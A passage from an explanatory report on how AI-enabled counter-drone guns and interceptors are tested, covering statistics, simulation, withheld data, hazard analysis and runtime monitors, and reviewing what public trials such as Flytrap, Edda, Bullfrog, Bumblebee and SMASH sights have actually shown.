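|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Near | Night | Rain | On | Low |
| Quadcopter | Middle | Day | Dry | On | High |
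| Quadcopter | Far | Day | Dry | Off | Low |
| First-person-view | Near | Day | Dry | Off | High |
| First-person-view | Middle | Night | Dry | Off | Low |
| First-person-view | Far | Day | Rain | On | Low |
| Fixed-wing | Near | Day | Dry | On | Low |
| Fixed-wing | Middle | Day | Rain | Off | High |
| Fixed-wing | Far | Night | Dry | Off | High |

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) lists this method, combinatorial testing, among the techniques for operational tests of AI-enabled weapons. With only nine engagements, testers can catch a turret whose tracker crashes whenever rain and jamming coincide. But nine engagements are far too few to estimate a hit rate, and they can miss a fault that occurs only when three settings combine.

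Testers can also use the results of earlier engagements to plan later ones. If 50 engagements suggest that rain hardly matters but jamming does, most of the remaining runs should test the turret under jamming. The plan has to state the stopping rule in advance, because a team that checks the results after every engagement and stops as soon as they look good will overrate the turret.

### What simulation adds

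A computer can run 1,440 simulated engagements overnight without destroying any drones. It can also simulate situations that would be dangerous on a range, such as a crowded aircraft passing behind the target. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends alternating between methods that cover a huge number of situations roughly and methods that cover a few accurately. Testers can use live firing to check whether the weaknesses they find in simulation are real.

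This only works if the simulator resembles the world in the ways that matter. The testers should run the turret's actual software inside it, and the guidebook recommends simulators that the government owns, so that the developer doesn't supply the simulator used to test its own product. Some decision software runs properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation may change the software's behavior.

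Live firing can expose a bad simulator fairly quickly, but confirming a good one is harder. Suppose the simulation predicts that a turret will hit 90 percent of drones, and in 20 live engagements it hits 13. If the prediction were right, a result that poor would occur in about one such trial in 400, so the simulator is almost certainly wrong. If the turret instead hit 18 of the 20, the result would match the prediction exactly, but a turret with a true hit rate of only 75 percent would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time.

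Running a million simulated engagements removes nearly all the random error from a simulator's estimates, but it doesn't correct errors in how the simulator models the world. For example, a simulation that doesn't include starlings can't measure how often the turret would mistake them for drones.

Testers can also mix real and simulated parts, which is called live, virtual and constructive testing. For example, a real crew might track one real drone while a computer adds 29 simulated ones to their screen. The army then learns something about a mass attack without buying 30 targets, as long as the simulated drones look and behave like real ones on the screen.

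### Scoring rules and who keeps the data

Suppose the turret faces 20 drones. It destroys 16 and hits two more, which wobble but fly on to the depot. In the last two engagements, its radar restarts and it never fires.

The hit rate depends on how the team counts. The weapon struck 18 of the 20 drones, or 90 percent. Excluding the two runs with radar restarts as "no test" raises the rate to 100 percent. Counting only the 16 destroyed drones gives 80 percent, which is the right figure for a depot because the other four got through. The usual justification for a "no test" ruling is that something outside the weapon went wrong. That is fair when a target drone's battery dies on the way in, but not when the turret's own radar fails, since the radar would fail in war too. The team should write the scoring rules before the trial and, where possible, have them applied by people who don't know which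 weapon was firing.

Scoring also needs an independent record of what happened, which testers call ground truth. CEN's *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a counter-drone test method published by the European Committee for Standardization, provides for satellite trackers, weather stations and synchronised clocks. Synchronisation matters because if the turret's clock and the drone's tracker differ by half a second, a drone flying at 20 metres a second appears 10 metres from where it was. The method is a workshop agreement, not an official European standard, and its ten scenarios are mostly civilian, such as prisons, airports and stadiums. Its performance tests concentrate on detecting, tracking and identifying drones, so an army testing a gun would have to add firing tests.

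*Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology* (Feeney, 2026) describes Warden, a May 2026 event at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia where 17 companies tried lasers, jammers and an interceptor drone against more than a dozen types of target. The companies submitted data they had collected from their own systems to a US Army research centre, which compared it with ground truth, the drones' actual flight paths. That comparison would show whether a company's radar had tracked a drone in the wrong place. It works less well if companies can choose which recordings to submit, so in a purchasing trial the testers should copy the full logs themselves. The centre's director told Feeney, "There are no failures for our industry partners, just opportunities to improve." That attitude suits an event meant to help developers, but it must be possible for a system to fail a trial that decides a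 purchase.

American testers now have a common standard for such records. In March 2026 Task Force 401 issued guidelines meant to make counter-drone tests repeatable and to keep data out of "disparate silos of unknown provenance and inconsistent quality", according to a summary quoted by DefenseScoop (2026). *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech* (Smith, 2026) reports that every evaluation has to capture the same core performance data. The task force later released the full unclassified text, which the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name for itself) announced in *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations*.

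Testers first applied the guidelines at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise in Lithuania with more than 20 counter-drone systems. *Joint interagency task force enables standardized counter-UAS assessment* (Scher, 2026) reports that an Army team supported the instrumented data collection and that the results are available to all the services and to other agencies in the task force. Sharing data should reduce duplicate testing, but it doesn't make two trials comparable if one took place in bright sunshine and the other in fog.

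### How much do twenty hits prove?

If the turret hits 20 drones out of 20, its true hit rate (the share it would hit over a very long series of similar engagements) could still be well below 100 percent. If the true rate were 86 percent, the chance of 20 hits in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. At a true rate of 80 percent, it would be about 1 percent. Statisticians usually use a 5 percent cutoff and report that the result supports a true rate above about 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This is a one-sided bound because it limits only how low the true rate could be.

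| Result | Observed hit rate | True rate that the result supports (95% confidence, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | Above 72% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | Above 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | Above 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | Above 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | Above 99% |

A single miss in 20 trials lowers the lower bound on the true success rate by 8 points, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the number of trials. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their weapons, reported that the Drone Killer Cartridge, which fires a cluster of projectiles from a rifle or machine gun, had a 92 percent success rate in a demonstration in Indiana. Eleven successes in 12 trials would round to 92 percent and support a true rate above 66 percent, while 92 in 100 would support a rate above 86 percent.

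Rare mistakes are much harder to rule out. Suppose the army requires that the turret fire on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the friendly drones that fly past. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* passes would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5 percent at 2,995 passes. If the turret made one mistake, the testers would need about 4,740 passes. As a rough rule, *n* runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

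A turret that meets the requirement would often fail this test. If its true error rate were 1 in 2,000, half the rate the requirement allows, it would get through 2,995 passes without a mistake only about 22 percent of the time. An army that wants such turrets to pass has to run a longer trial or demand a turret much better than it needs.

Three hundred passes by friendly drones without an error would show an error rate below about 1 in 100. Few armies will fly thousands of passes for every version of the software, so any stronger claim has to rely partly on simulation, or on restrictions such as a firing sector that friendly drones avoid.

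These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, which is often untrue. Ten engagements on one afternoon share the same light, wind and crew. If results within each batch of ten have a correlation of 0.2, 1,440 engagements provide about as much information as 514 independent ones. Software makes the problem worse. Flying the same friendly drone along the same path 2,995 times mostly shows that the turret doesn't fire at that drone on that path.

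### Comparing two turrets

Suppose turret A hits 18 of 20 drones and turret B hits 14 of 20. This is weak evidence that A is better. If the turrets were equally good, chance alone would split the eight misses at least as unevenly as two and six about 24 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Testers usually require this figure to be below 5 percent before they call a difference real.

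The result doesn't show that the turrets are equal either. A true gap of 20 percentage points would matter a great deal to a depot, and this trial was too small to detect it reliably. If A's true rate is 90 percent and B's is 70 percent, the army needs roughly 60 to 70 engagements per turret for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If both cost the same and somebody has to choose today, buying A is still sensible, but it would be a mistake to report that the trial proved A better.

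Looking at many small groups causes the opposite error. If a turret has a 90 percent chance of hitting a drone in each of the 144 combinations, and each combination is tested ten times, luck alone will probably produce six or fewer hits in about two of them. An analyst might then report a weakness that doesn't exist, such as one against fixed-wing drones on wet nights. Repeating the suspicious combinations is an inexpensive way to check before anyone redesigns the turret.

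### Test data that the developer never sees

Before live firing, testers can run the turret's image software on recorded pictures, which costs very little. But a developer who has seen the pictures can tune the software to them, on purpose or not. The Department of Defense manual therefore separates four sets of data:

- Training data, from which the software learns.
- Validation data, which developers use to check its progress and adjust its settings.
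- Test data, for assessing the finished model, which developers and testers share.
- Independent test data, which the testers keep from the developers.

The independent set must not share any examples with the others. It must also include unfamiliar material, such as a new drone model or a snowy background, and some faulty inputs. Under the manual, the set is expected to grow over time.

Withholding the test data prevents a gradual kind of cheating that may be unintentional. If a company tries 50 versions of its software on a shared test set and submits the best, part of that version's lead is luck with those particular pictures and will disappear on new ones.

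Testers should hold back whole flights, and preferably whole locations, from the developer rather than individual examples, because two video frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. They also have to limit how much they reveal after each attempt, because a developer who gets a detailed score on the secret test set every week will slowly learn what is in it.

### Adversarial testing

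Ordinary test runs sample the conditions the turret will probably meet, but an enemy will look for the ones it handles worst. In adversarial testing, a team or a search program plays the enemy and keeps changing its attack until something fails. It might fly a drone in from the direction of the sun or send a cheap decoy first. The testers then fix the fault and start again.

Failures found by a hostile team don't give an error rate. If the team makes the turret fail in 12 of 200 attempts, that doesn't mean the turret will fail 6 percent of the time, because the team was trying to cause failures. If the team finds no failures, it may not have thought of an attack that would work. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that the assumptions about the adversary may not represent real threats. A sensible trial plan budgets separately for random and hostile runs and never combines their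 scores.

### Looking for hazards before firing

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed. For example, an operator may press the stop button exactly as trained, but be reacting to video that is a second old. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for finding such accidents on paper.

1. List the losses to avoid, such as a destroyed friendly aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them.
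2. Draw the control structure. For the turret, a commander directs an operator, the operator controls the software and the software controls the gun, while information flows back from the cameras.
3. Go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third step uses four standard questions. For the command "stop firing", they lead to cases like these:

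| How a command can be unsafe | Example for "stop firing" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A friendly drone enters the sector and the operator doesn't notice |
| Somebody gives it | The operator stops the gun while a bomber drone is diving on the depot |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator presses stop after the burst has left the barrel |
| It lasts too long or too short a time | The operator releases the button before the friendly drone is clear |

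The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which a team applied STPA to the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. One issue was that the handover between human and software was sometimes ambiguous. Another was that the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might itself have been unsafe.

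That is a strong result for a method that needs experts but little equipment. It is only one case, though, and the count of 50 depends on what the team regarded as a separate issue. STPA also produces no probabilities. Testers can use it to choose a scenario, such as an engagement with delayed video, but not to estimate how often the delay will cause an accident. A weak team of analysts may miss the delay altogether.

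### Runtime monitors and proofs

A runtime monitor is separate software that checks the main program's commands while the weapon is working and blocks those that break a rule. For example, if a turret's AI issues a command to fire at something outside its permitted sector, the monitor keeps the gun from firing.

The Department of Defense guidebook allows weaker evidence about the AI itself when a weapon has a validated monitor. The AI may be too complicated for anyone to predict, but the monitor can be a few hundred lines of ordinary code. Engineers can sometimes check such code with formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every possible state of the program. They might prove that the fire command never reaches the gun while the barrel points outside the sector, which no number of test runs could guarantee.

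But a monitor can enforce only what it can measure. A sensor on the mount reliably measures the barrel's angle, but it is much harder to establish whether the object in the sights is friendly. A monitor that relies on the AI's camera and classifier will repeat the AI's mistakes. To avoid them, it would need separate information, such as a signal from the friendly drone, which jamming might block. So a monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed for "never fire outside this sector" but does much less for "never fire at a friend". The proof also covers only the program, so a loose angle sensor could still let the gun fire outside its sector.

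### Putting the evidence together

By this point the army has live results, simulations, hazard analyses and proofs, and has to decide whether they justify fielding the turret. It can set out its reasoning in an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. The claim might be that at this depot the turret will fire on fewer than 1 in 1,000 passing friendly drones. The evidence might be 300 clean live passes, 100,000 simulated ones and a verified sector limit. Live testing alone would need 2,995 clean passes to support that claim at 95% confidence, so the army has to explain why the simulated drones are enough like the real ones to make up the difference.

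*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It covers agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own tools and remembers earlier work. The paper concludes that the case for such a system is most likely to fail in the argument from test results to behaviour in service. Results may meet every procedural requirement and still not justify conclusions about that behaviour. The paper recommends making narrower claims, such as claims about a strictly limited mission, and stating when the evidence expires.

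Their conclusions don't transfer directly to a turret whose classifier stays fixed after training. They matter more if an AI agent in a command post assigns targets to several turrets, because the agent's behaviour could change as it accumulates memory, even if nobody installs an update. The advice about narrow claims is good for simple weapons too, since an army can defend a claim about one depot and four kinds of drone far more easily than a claim that the turret is safe.

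An assurance case can also make thin evidence look more convincing than it is. The Department of Defense guidebook says that overall confidence is hard to assess when parts of the case rest on subjective judgement. It helps to have a reviewer whose job is to find flaws in the case.

### After an update

If the turret passes and the company retrains its classifier six months later, the trial results strictly apply only to the earlier version. Repeating the whole trial would be slow, but it would be reckless to ignore the update.

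Testers can start with an inexpensive step, playing the recordings from the original trial through both versions of the software. If the versions give different results for 40 drones in 5,000, the testers can study those 40 and then stage similar engagements on the range. They also need to test in some new conditions, because replaying the recordings won't reveal problems that the recordings don't contain.

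The guidebook also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new results. Suppose the old version hit 90 of 100 drones. The testers might count that record at one-fifth of its weight, as if it were 18 hits in 20. If the new version then hits 10 of 10, the combined estimate is 28 of 30, or 93 percent. The method needs far fewer test shots, but the testers must choose the weight by judging how much the update changed the system, because the mathematics cannot determine it. A company that wants to finish testing quickly will argue for a larger weight.

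The American requirement to keep testing after fielding makes sense because, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and many of the gravest failures are very rare. The guidebook recommends collecting logs and user reports from fielded systems and having test teams attack them as an enemy would. Ten turrets that each meet ten friendly drones a day will have 3,000 encounters in a month, about as many as the 1-in-1,000 claim required, but any mistakes will involve real friendly drones.

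### Which of these methods are mature?

Designed experiments and confidence bounds are the most settled part of this subject, and they long predate autonomous weapons. The guidebook describes live, virtual and constructive testing as "emerging as a proven method", and states that future autonomous systems will likely require testing after acceptance. The manual treats supervised learning as the most mature area for operational testing and does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI.

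The guidebook's summary is most direct about people and machines working together, describing the department's models and measures as "not yet comprehensive or mature". This affects the depot turret because testers know how to bound its hit rate but have much weaker tools for showing that an operator understands what the turret is doing and will stop it in time.

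## What have trials of counter-drone guns and interceptors shown?

Since the summer of 2025, US soldiers have shot down small drones with several kinds of gun and interceptor in live trials, sometimes with software doing most of the aiming. Almost no public accounts give the number of misses. The few published hit rates are for a rifle sight. The broadest independent test ended in March 2020 and mostly covered jammers.

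### Why is a small drone hard to hit?

The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) lists the size, speed and altitude of drones among the difficulties for defenders. Turning can make a drone just as hard to hit with a gun, because aiming ahead of it works well only if it flies predictably.

Suppose a first-person-view drone 30 centimetres across turns just as a gun fires at it, accelerating sideways at 10 metres per second squared (about the acceleration of a falling stone). A bullet takes about 0.12 seconds to travel 100 metres, by which time the drone is only 7 centimetres from its predicted position, so the bullet can still hit. The error grows to about 2.5 metres at 500 metres, where the bullet takes 0.7 seconds to arrive, and to nearly 10 metres at 800 metres, where it takes roughly 1.4 seconds.

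Automatic fire control uses the drone's range and speed to calculate where to aim, then either moves the gun or delays the shot until the barrel lines up. On a moving vehicle, it also has to correct for the vehicle's movement. If the vehicle pitches by one uncorrected degree as the gun fires, a shot at a drone 500 metres away misses by almost 9 metres.

Software can do all this much faster than a person, but it can't predict which way the drone's pilot will turn. To compensate, a turret can wait until the drone is close, or fire a cloud of pellets or a long burst so that one projectile is likely to hit. An interceptor drone can keep correcting its course until the collision, though it takes longer to arrive than a bullet and may have to chase a faster target.

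### The trials and who reported them

| Trial | Place and date | Weapons | Who reported the results | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of 11 systems in use | Five sites abroad, November 2019 to March 2020 | Nine jammers, one gun, one interceptor | Independent test office | 281 flights, no success rate |
| Flytrap 4.0 | Poland, August 2025 | Gun on an armoured vehicle | US Army | "Multiple" drones defeated |
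| Flytrap 4.5 | Germany, November 2025 | Rifles, machine guns, net-shooting drones | US Army and invited journalists | Dozens of drones downed |
| Golden Shield | Texas, April 2026 | Linked sensors and weapons | US Army | None |
| Fire control test | Maryland, April 2026 | Gun on a moving vehicle | US Army | None |
| Bumblebee assessments | North Carolina and Georgia, 2026 | Interceptor drones | Officials and invited journalists | No hit rate |
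| Sandhills 2.0 | North Carolina, August 2026 | Shotgun turret | US Army and invited journalists | Two hits seen by a reporter |
| Dutch rifle sight trial | Austria | Rifles with automatic fire control | The maker | 67 of 67 drones hit |

### What independent testers have found

The office of the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) oversaw the 2019–20 test. A joint military team tested the 11 systems at five sites in the US Central Command area where troops already had them, as installed and under the local rules of engagement. A team playing the enemy flew commercial drones weighing less than 20 pounds (9 kilograms).

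Most systems could detect the drones adequately, but defeating them remained difficult. Combinations of systems did best. Some systems were unreliable, several had operators with little training or experience, and lengthy rules of engagement delayed shots. A laboratory test would probably have missed the last two problems.

The main finding is hard to apply to guns because nine of the 11 systems worked by jamming. The other two were the Land-Based Phalanx, a 20 mm gun, and Howler, which launches Coyote interceptor drones. The testers also flew no swarms, and security software on their drones may have affected the results. The evidence still contributed to a decision in May 2020, when the defense secretary accepted a recommendation to cut the 28 types of counter-drone system in service to 7.

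DOT&E also recommended standard measures so that officials could compare systems. The counter-drone task force issued its testing guidelines in March 2026, six years after these tests ended.

DOT&E's *Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (M-SHORAD) Increment 1* summarises a second independent assessment, which ran from October to December 2020. The assessment covered an armoured Stryker vehicle with guns and missiles, built to shoot down helicopters, aeroplanes and fairly large drones. DOT&E concluded that the Army needed to overcome "several challenges" to show that the vehicle was effective. The Army had not followed the approved test plan, partly because pandemic restrictions left it without a helicopter target, and had not tested the vehicle under jamming. The Army fielded one platoon early.

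The maker has since reported better results. It says new detection and fire control software let the same type of vehicle defeat small drones in a US government test, according to Defence Leaders' *Leonardo DRS Software Upgrade Lets SGT STOUT Defeat Small Drone Swarms*. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account of the test.

An anti-drone laser had even less testing. DOT&E's *Directed Energy Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (DE M-SHORAD)* reports that the Army sent four prototypes abroad in February 2024, before planned technical tests could begin. Army testers ran a three-day assessment that June, but DOT&E did not approve the plan or observe the event, and it judged the data too limited for even an early evaluation. DOT&E later cancelled a report on the early fielding because the Army had abandoned the programme.

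None of this work covers the newest guns and interceptors. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Edda, Bullfrog or Bumblebee, the three weapons that have had most of the recent publicity. The office mainly oversees large programmes and those that attract strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, so contracts worth a few million dollars can easily be left off its oversight list.

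### Project Flytrap

Project Flytrap is a series of US Army counter-drone exercises in Europe that have also involved British soldiers. Flytrap 4.5 ran from November 10 to 21, 2025, at Putlos, on Germany's Baltic coast, according to the U.S. Army's *Air defenders in Europe test new counter-UAS technologies during Project Flytrap 4.5*. More than 200 companies applied and the Army chose 20.

Defense One's *Counter-drone warfare at scale?* describes a day on which soldiers brought down dozens of large and small drones with .50-calibre machine guns, specially equipped rifles and drones that shoot nets. One company supplied an aiming aid for shooting at drones. Journalists and foreign officers watched demonstrations on November 21. The article does not include how many shots were fired or how many drones escaped, and it is unclear whether the targets took evasive action.

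Flytrap may have tested data links better than guns. Brigadier General Curtis King told Defense One that the Army had combined data from many sensors and passed it to units with "no latency". Every network has some delay, so he presumably meant the delay was too short to notice. A published figure would have been useful, because a drone flying at 30 metres a second moves 6 metres during a delay of a fifth of a second. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army enhances C-UAS data flow and interoperability during Project Flytrap 4.5* said the data network also helped the Army find out early whether companies' systems could connect and perform as claimed.

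Unmanned Airspace reports that four companies each won $350,000 at Flytrap. One of them, Armaments Research Company, makes portable equipment for tracing drones, so the prizes weren't necessarily for shooting at drones.

In a separate exercise in Poland that month, US, Polish and Romanian soldiers trained for 10 days with Merops, an interceptor system already in use in Ukraine. They then used it on November 18 against a drone imitating a Russian Shahed, according to Defense Daily's *Recent C-UAS Exercises Demonstrate Advances In Lowering Costs* (2025). A Shahed is much bigger than a quadcopter and usually flies a steadier course, so success against one would not show that Merops can catch a small drone that keeps turning.

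*BLADE Cuts Down Drones During Project Flytrap 4.0* (Rider, 2025) reports on a gun test from an earlier round, in which soldiers in Poland defeated multiple drones at 500 to 800 metres on August 1, 2025. They used BLADE, a counter-drone system attached to a Stryker's remotely operated weapon station. When some drones flew at the same time, the system defeated one and then another within seconds.

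Hits at 500 to 800 metres are impressive if the drones were turning, but less so if they hovered or flew straight. It is also much easier to shoot from a parked vehicle than a moving one, and a photograph in the U.S. Army's *BLADE cuts down drones at Project Flytrap 4.0* shows the Stryker waiting for drones in a static formation.

Two drones at once is also a light attack compared with a test by the Pentagon's former joint counter-drone office, which sent up to 50 drones of different sizes and speeds towards a defended area from all sides. Colonel Michael Parent said afterwards that no single capability could defeat such an attack, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Military May Prototype Counter-Drone Systems Next Year*. Army Times' *Project Flytrap shows there’s no ‘silver bullet’ for countering drones* (2025) reports that Army leaders drew much the same lesson from the first Flytrap rounds. The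 2019–20 tests also favoured combined systems, so the need for more than one capability is one of the better supported conclusions about counter-drone weapons.

### Golden Shield and firing on the move

From April 7 to 9, 2026, the 1st Cavalry Division tested Golden Shield at Fort Hood in Texas. The system links sensors and weapons on several vehicles so that armoured units can defend themselves while driving. According to the U.S. Army's *1st Cavalry Division tests 'Golden Shield' counter-drone system* (2026), a sensor on one vehicle detected and classified a hostile drone, then sent data and an engagement command to an autonomous weapon on another vehicle. The weapon was then meant to destroy the drone. The Army called this the first live demonstration of its kind.

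The operator's role in Golden Shield is unclear because the Army doesn't explain whether anyone had to approve the engagement command. In one passage the Army describes a system that automatically detects, tracks and engages threats, which might make it an operator-supervised weapon. In another it describes automation of the "detect, track and cue process", which could leave the decision to fire to a soldier and might make the system semi-autonomous.

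The Army also says the network speeds up engagements and reduces soldiers' mental workload, but it publishes no times, workload scores, or counts of shots or hits. The workload claim seems premature. An officer in the division said the next step was to bring the systems into armoured units' training, where tank crews would have to manage them during their normal work. That would be a much better test than one run largely by specialists and companies.

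The same month, Army engineers tested automatic fire control on a moving vehicle at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (Barth, 2026) describes how they adapted Gunslinger, software originally developed for an attack helicopter project, to aim a ground vehicle's remotely operated weapon station at drones. The software uses data from the vehicle's sensors to keep the gun on target while the vehicle moves.

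In this modest, early developmental test, the gun destroyed some drones, and the deputy project leader described the results as promising. The developers plan to make both the vehicle and the drones faster in later tests, so the April speeds were presumably below those they eventually want to handle. Barth reports that the finished software will reduce the number of rounds needed per drone, but does not say how many were needed in April or how the operator and software divide the work.

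### A shotgun turret on a self-driving truck

Edda is a turret with a 12-gauge shotgun, made by the Texas company 9 Mothers. The Army tried it from August 17 to 28, 2026 at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, during Sandhills 2.0, an experiment in clearing obstacles with robots. Two of the experiment's four self-driving Ford F-250 trucks carried the turret. An earlier round of the project had produced a ground vehicle that went to Ukraine without any protection against drones. The engineers concluded they had to add some, according to Roaten in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*.

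Edda detects drones with acoustic sensors and then tracks them by camera. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) describes the gun as "human-authorized", so a person apparently has to permit the shot. It reports that the truck locked onto drones and shot them down "within seconds". An Axios reporter saw the turret destroy two targets as they flew overhead (*At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"*, 2026). The truck was parked at one end of the range, and neither account mentions Edda firing while the truck was moving.

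This is fairly good evidence that Edda can hit a nearby drone, because an outsider saw it happen and the short range makes the result believable. The maker says the turret has a range of 10 to 100 metres against fast 7-inch-class drones, a common size for first-person-view drones. At those distances the pellets arrive before a drone can turn very far.

The short range leaves little time, though. A drone approaching at 30 metres a second crosses the zone between 100 and 10 metres in 3 seconds. If Edda needs one second per drone, it can stop at most three that arrive together, and a person must give authorisation within the same 3 seconds. Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* reports that the turret is meant to stop coordinated attacks, but the two hits at Fort Bragg are weak evidence that it can.

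The makers told Shephard that Edda can engage drones for as little as $7 per target, which must be based on an assumed number of shells per target. The chief executive of 9 Mothers said the turret had completed "a large number" of tests but could not disclose further details. To judge the turret fairly, the Army would also need to compare it with a soldier using a shotgun.

### Can the Marines' Bullfrog turret track people?

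Bullfrog, made by the American company Allen Control Systems, uses cameras and AI to aim a machine gun. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose it for a $6.2 million prototype contract, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026). The Marines plan to add it to L-MADIS, a counter-drone system on two light vehicles. L-MADIS relied on jamming when DOT&E tested it alongside other systems in 2019–20, so a gun could help against drones that a jammer can't stop.

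The Marines have not published trial results to accompany their decision to buy Bullfrog. Most of the performance figures come from the maker, including a range of 800 metres, a rate of fire of 850 rounds a minute and a pointing accuracy better than one minute of arc (one-sixtieth of a degree). At 800 metres, one minute of arc is an error of about 23 centimetres, less than the width of many small drones. But a turning drone could be several metres from its predicted position by the time the bullets arrive, so precise pointing alone won't ensure a hit at that range.

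The company also claims a cost per kill as low as $10. If a round costs about a dollar, $10 buys ten rounds, or 0.7 seconds of firing. The gun may need only ten rounds to destroy some drones, but the $10 figure is a best case.

TechSpot reports that company footage shows Bullfrog switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The outlet saw no software protection to prevent the turret from identifying people as targets. The footage is good evidence that the tracking software can follow more than drones. It is much weaker evidence about the Marines' version, whose settings could differ, and a promotional film can't show how reliably the software distinguishes people from other objects.

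A gunner can already aim almost any machine gun at people, but Bullfrog might add software that finds them and offers them as targets. Directive 3000.09 would require the senior review if the turret chose people by itself, but not if the operator selected each target.

Public descriptions disagree on whether an operator must approve Bullfrog's firing. TechSpot reports that Bullfrog finds and tracks targets, then presents them to an operator who must approve firing. Janes describes the system as fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", the usual phrase for a weapon that an operator supervises. Both could be right if Bullfrog has two modes. Which version the Marines are getting is also uncertain. TechSpot names the one with the 7.62 mm M240 machine gun, but the company did not answer when Janes asked which of the four versions it would supply.

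The Army may produce better evidence. It has a separate $1.5 million contract to fit the M240 version to at least two types of combat vehicle. In *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles*, Roaten reports that the company's chief executive expects a "big" live test with 1st Cavalry soldiers in October 2026.

### Bumblebee and the final intercept

Bumblebee, a quadcopter from the California company Perennial Autonomy, destroys drones by flying into them. Soldiers steer the first version, V1, all the way to the collision. With V2, the operator can press a button near the end to make the interceptor lock onto the enemy drone and fly the rest of the way by itself. The operator still picks the target, so V2 used this way appears to be semi-autonomous.

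The Pentagon's counter-drone task force tested both versions at Fort Bragg on April 23, 2026. SIGNAL Magazine's *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting* (2026) reports that young soldiers from the 82nd Airborne Division, working alone or in pairs, chased a target drone called the rabbit, operating at distances of up to 900 metres. The target stood in for a bomber or a spy drone in separate scenarios. Other soldiers helped with command and with finding the rabbit.

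The task force deliberately picked soldiers with very little counter-drone training. This was a good choice, because an expert pilot might hit the target without automatic guidance, making it hard to tell how much the guidance helps. The same soldiers could also have compared V1 with V2 fairly. V2 has better cameras as well as new software, so they would have needed to fly some V2 runs by hand to isolate the effect of automation.

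Officials told SIGNAL Magazine that V2 would be much more effective and rely less on the pilot's skill, but they didn't say how many intercepts either version had attempted or made. Their statements sound like expectations for a prototype, and an engineering assessment with experienced operators was due to start the following week.

The first formal assessment ended at Fort Benning, Georgia, in July. *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026) reports that soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment spent three weeks flying Bumblebees and trying to hit small drones. By then the task force had evaluated the Bumblebee V2 for a total of nine weeks that year. Its acquisition team was about to recommend either keeping the interceptor at the same stage or moving it to tests at several sites with different services.

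This sequence is more careful than a single demonstration, and officials could either proceed or wait. But outsiders don't know what standard Bumblebee had to meet. A $500 million contract that could pay for Bumblebee and two other drones was already in place in May, though the task force had not ordered anything through it by July.

### The few published hit rates

Most public hit rates for automatic fire control come from SMASH, a family of rifle sights made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter. A soldier finds a drone, locks the sight onto it and decides whether to shoot. The sight tracks the drone and lets the rifle fire only when it calculates that the shot will hit.

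Squadron Leader Hugo Morris of the RAF Regiment said that a trained user of the new sight has up to an 80 percent chance of hitting a drone with the first round, compared with zero for an ordinary sight, according to Forces News' *New intelligent sighting system lets British forces SMASH aerial drones*. He has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate, but the report gives no range, drone speed or number of shots, and "up to" suggests favourable conditions.

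The true hit rate with an ordinary sight is probably above zero. If ten soldiers each fired one round and all missed, the chance of a hit could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The improvement may still be real and large, but not infinite. The British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army’s close combat soldiers* describes only a "high probability of hit".

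Calibre Defence's *DSEI UK 2025* (2025) mentions a reported hit rate of 95 percent, which the outlet presumes applies at 100 to 200 metres. It also describes a British trial linked to Flytrap in which a weapon with a SMASH sight, probably a heavy machine gun, engaged a drone at 400 metres. The 95 percent may describe the same performance as Morris's 80 percent, because two rounds that each have an independent 80 percent chance of hitting have a 96 percent chance of at least one hit.

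A Dutch trial comes closest to a proper count. Smart Shooter reported that soldiers of the Dutch 13th Light Brigade using its sight hit all 67 drones in a two-day trial in the Austrian mountains, with no more than three shots for each. They fired at ranges of up to 200 metres, in fog and blowing snow. Taken at face value, this result suggests a true success rate above about 95 percent per drone. Because soldiers could fire up to three times at each drone, a sight that hit with only about 65 percent of single shots could also have produced this result.

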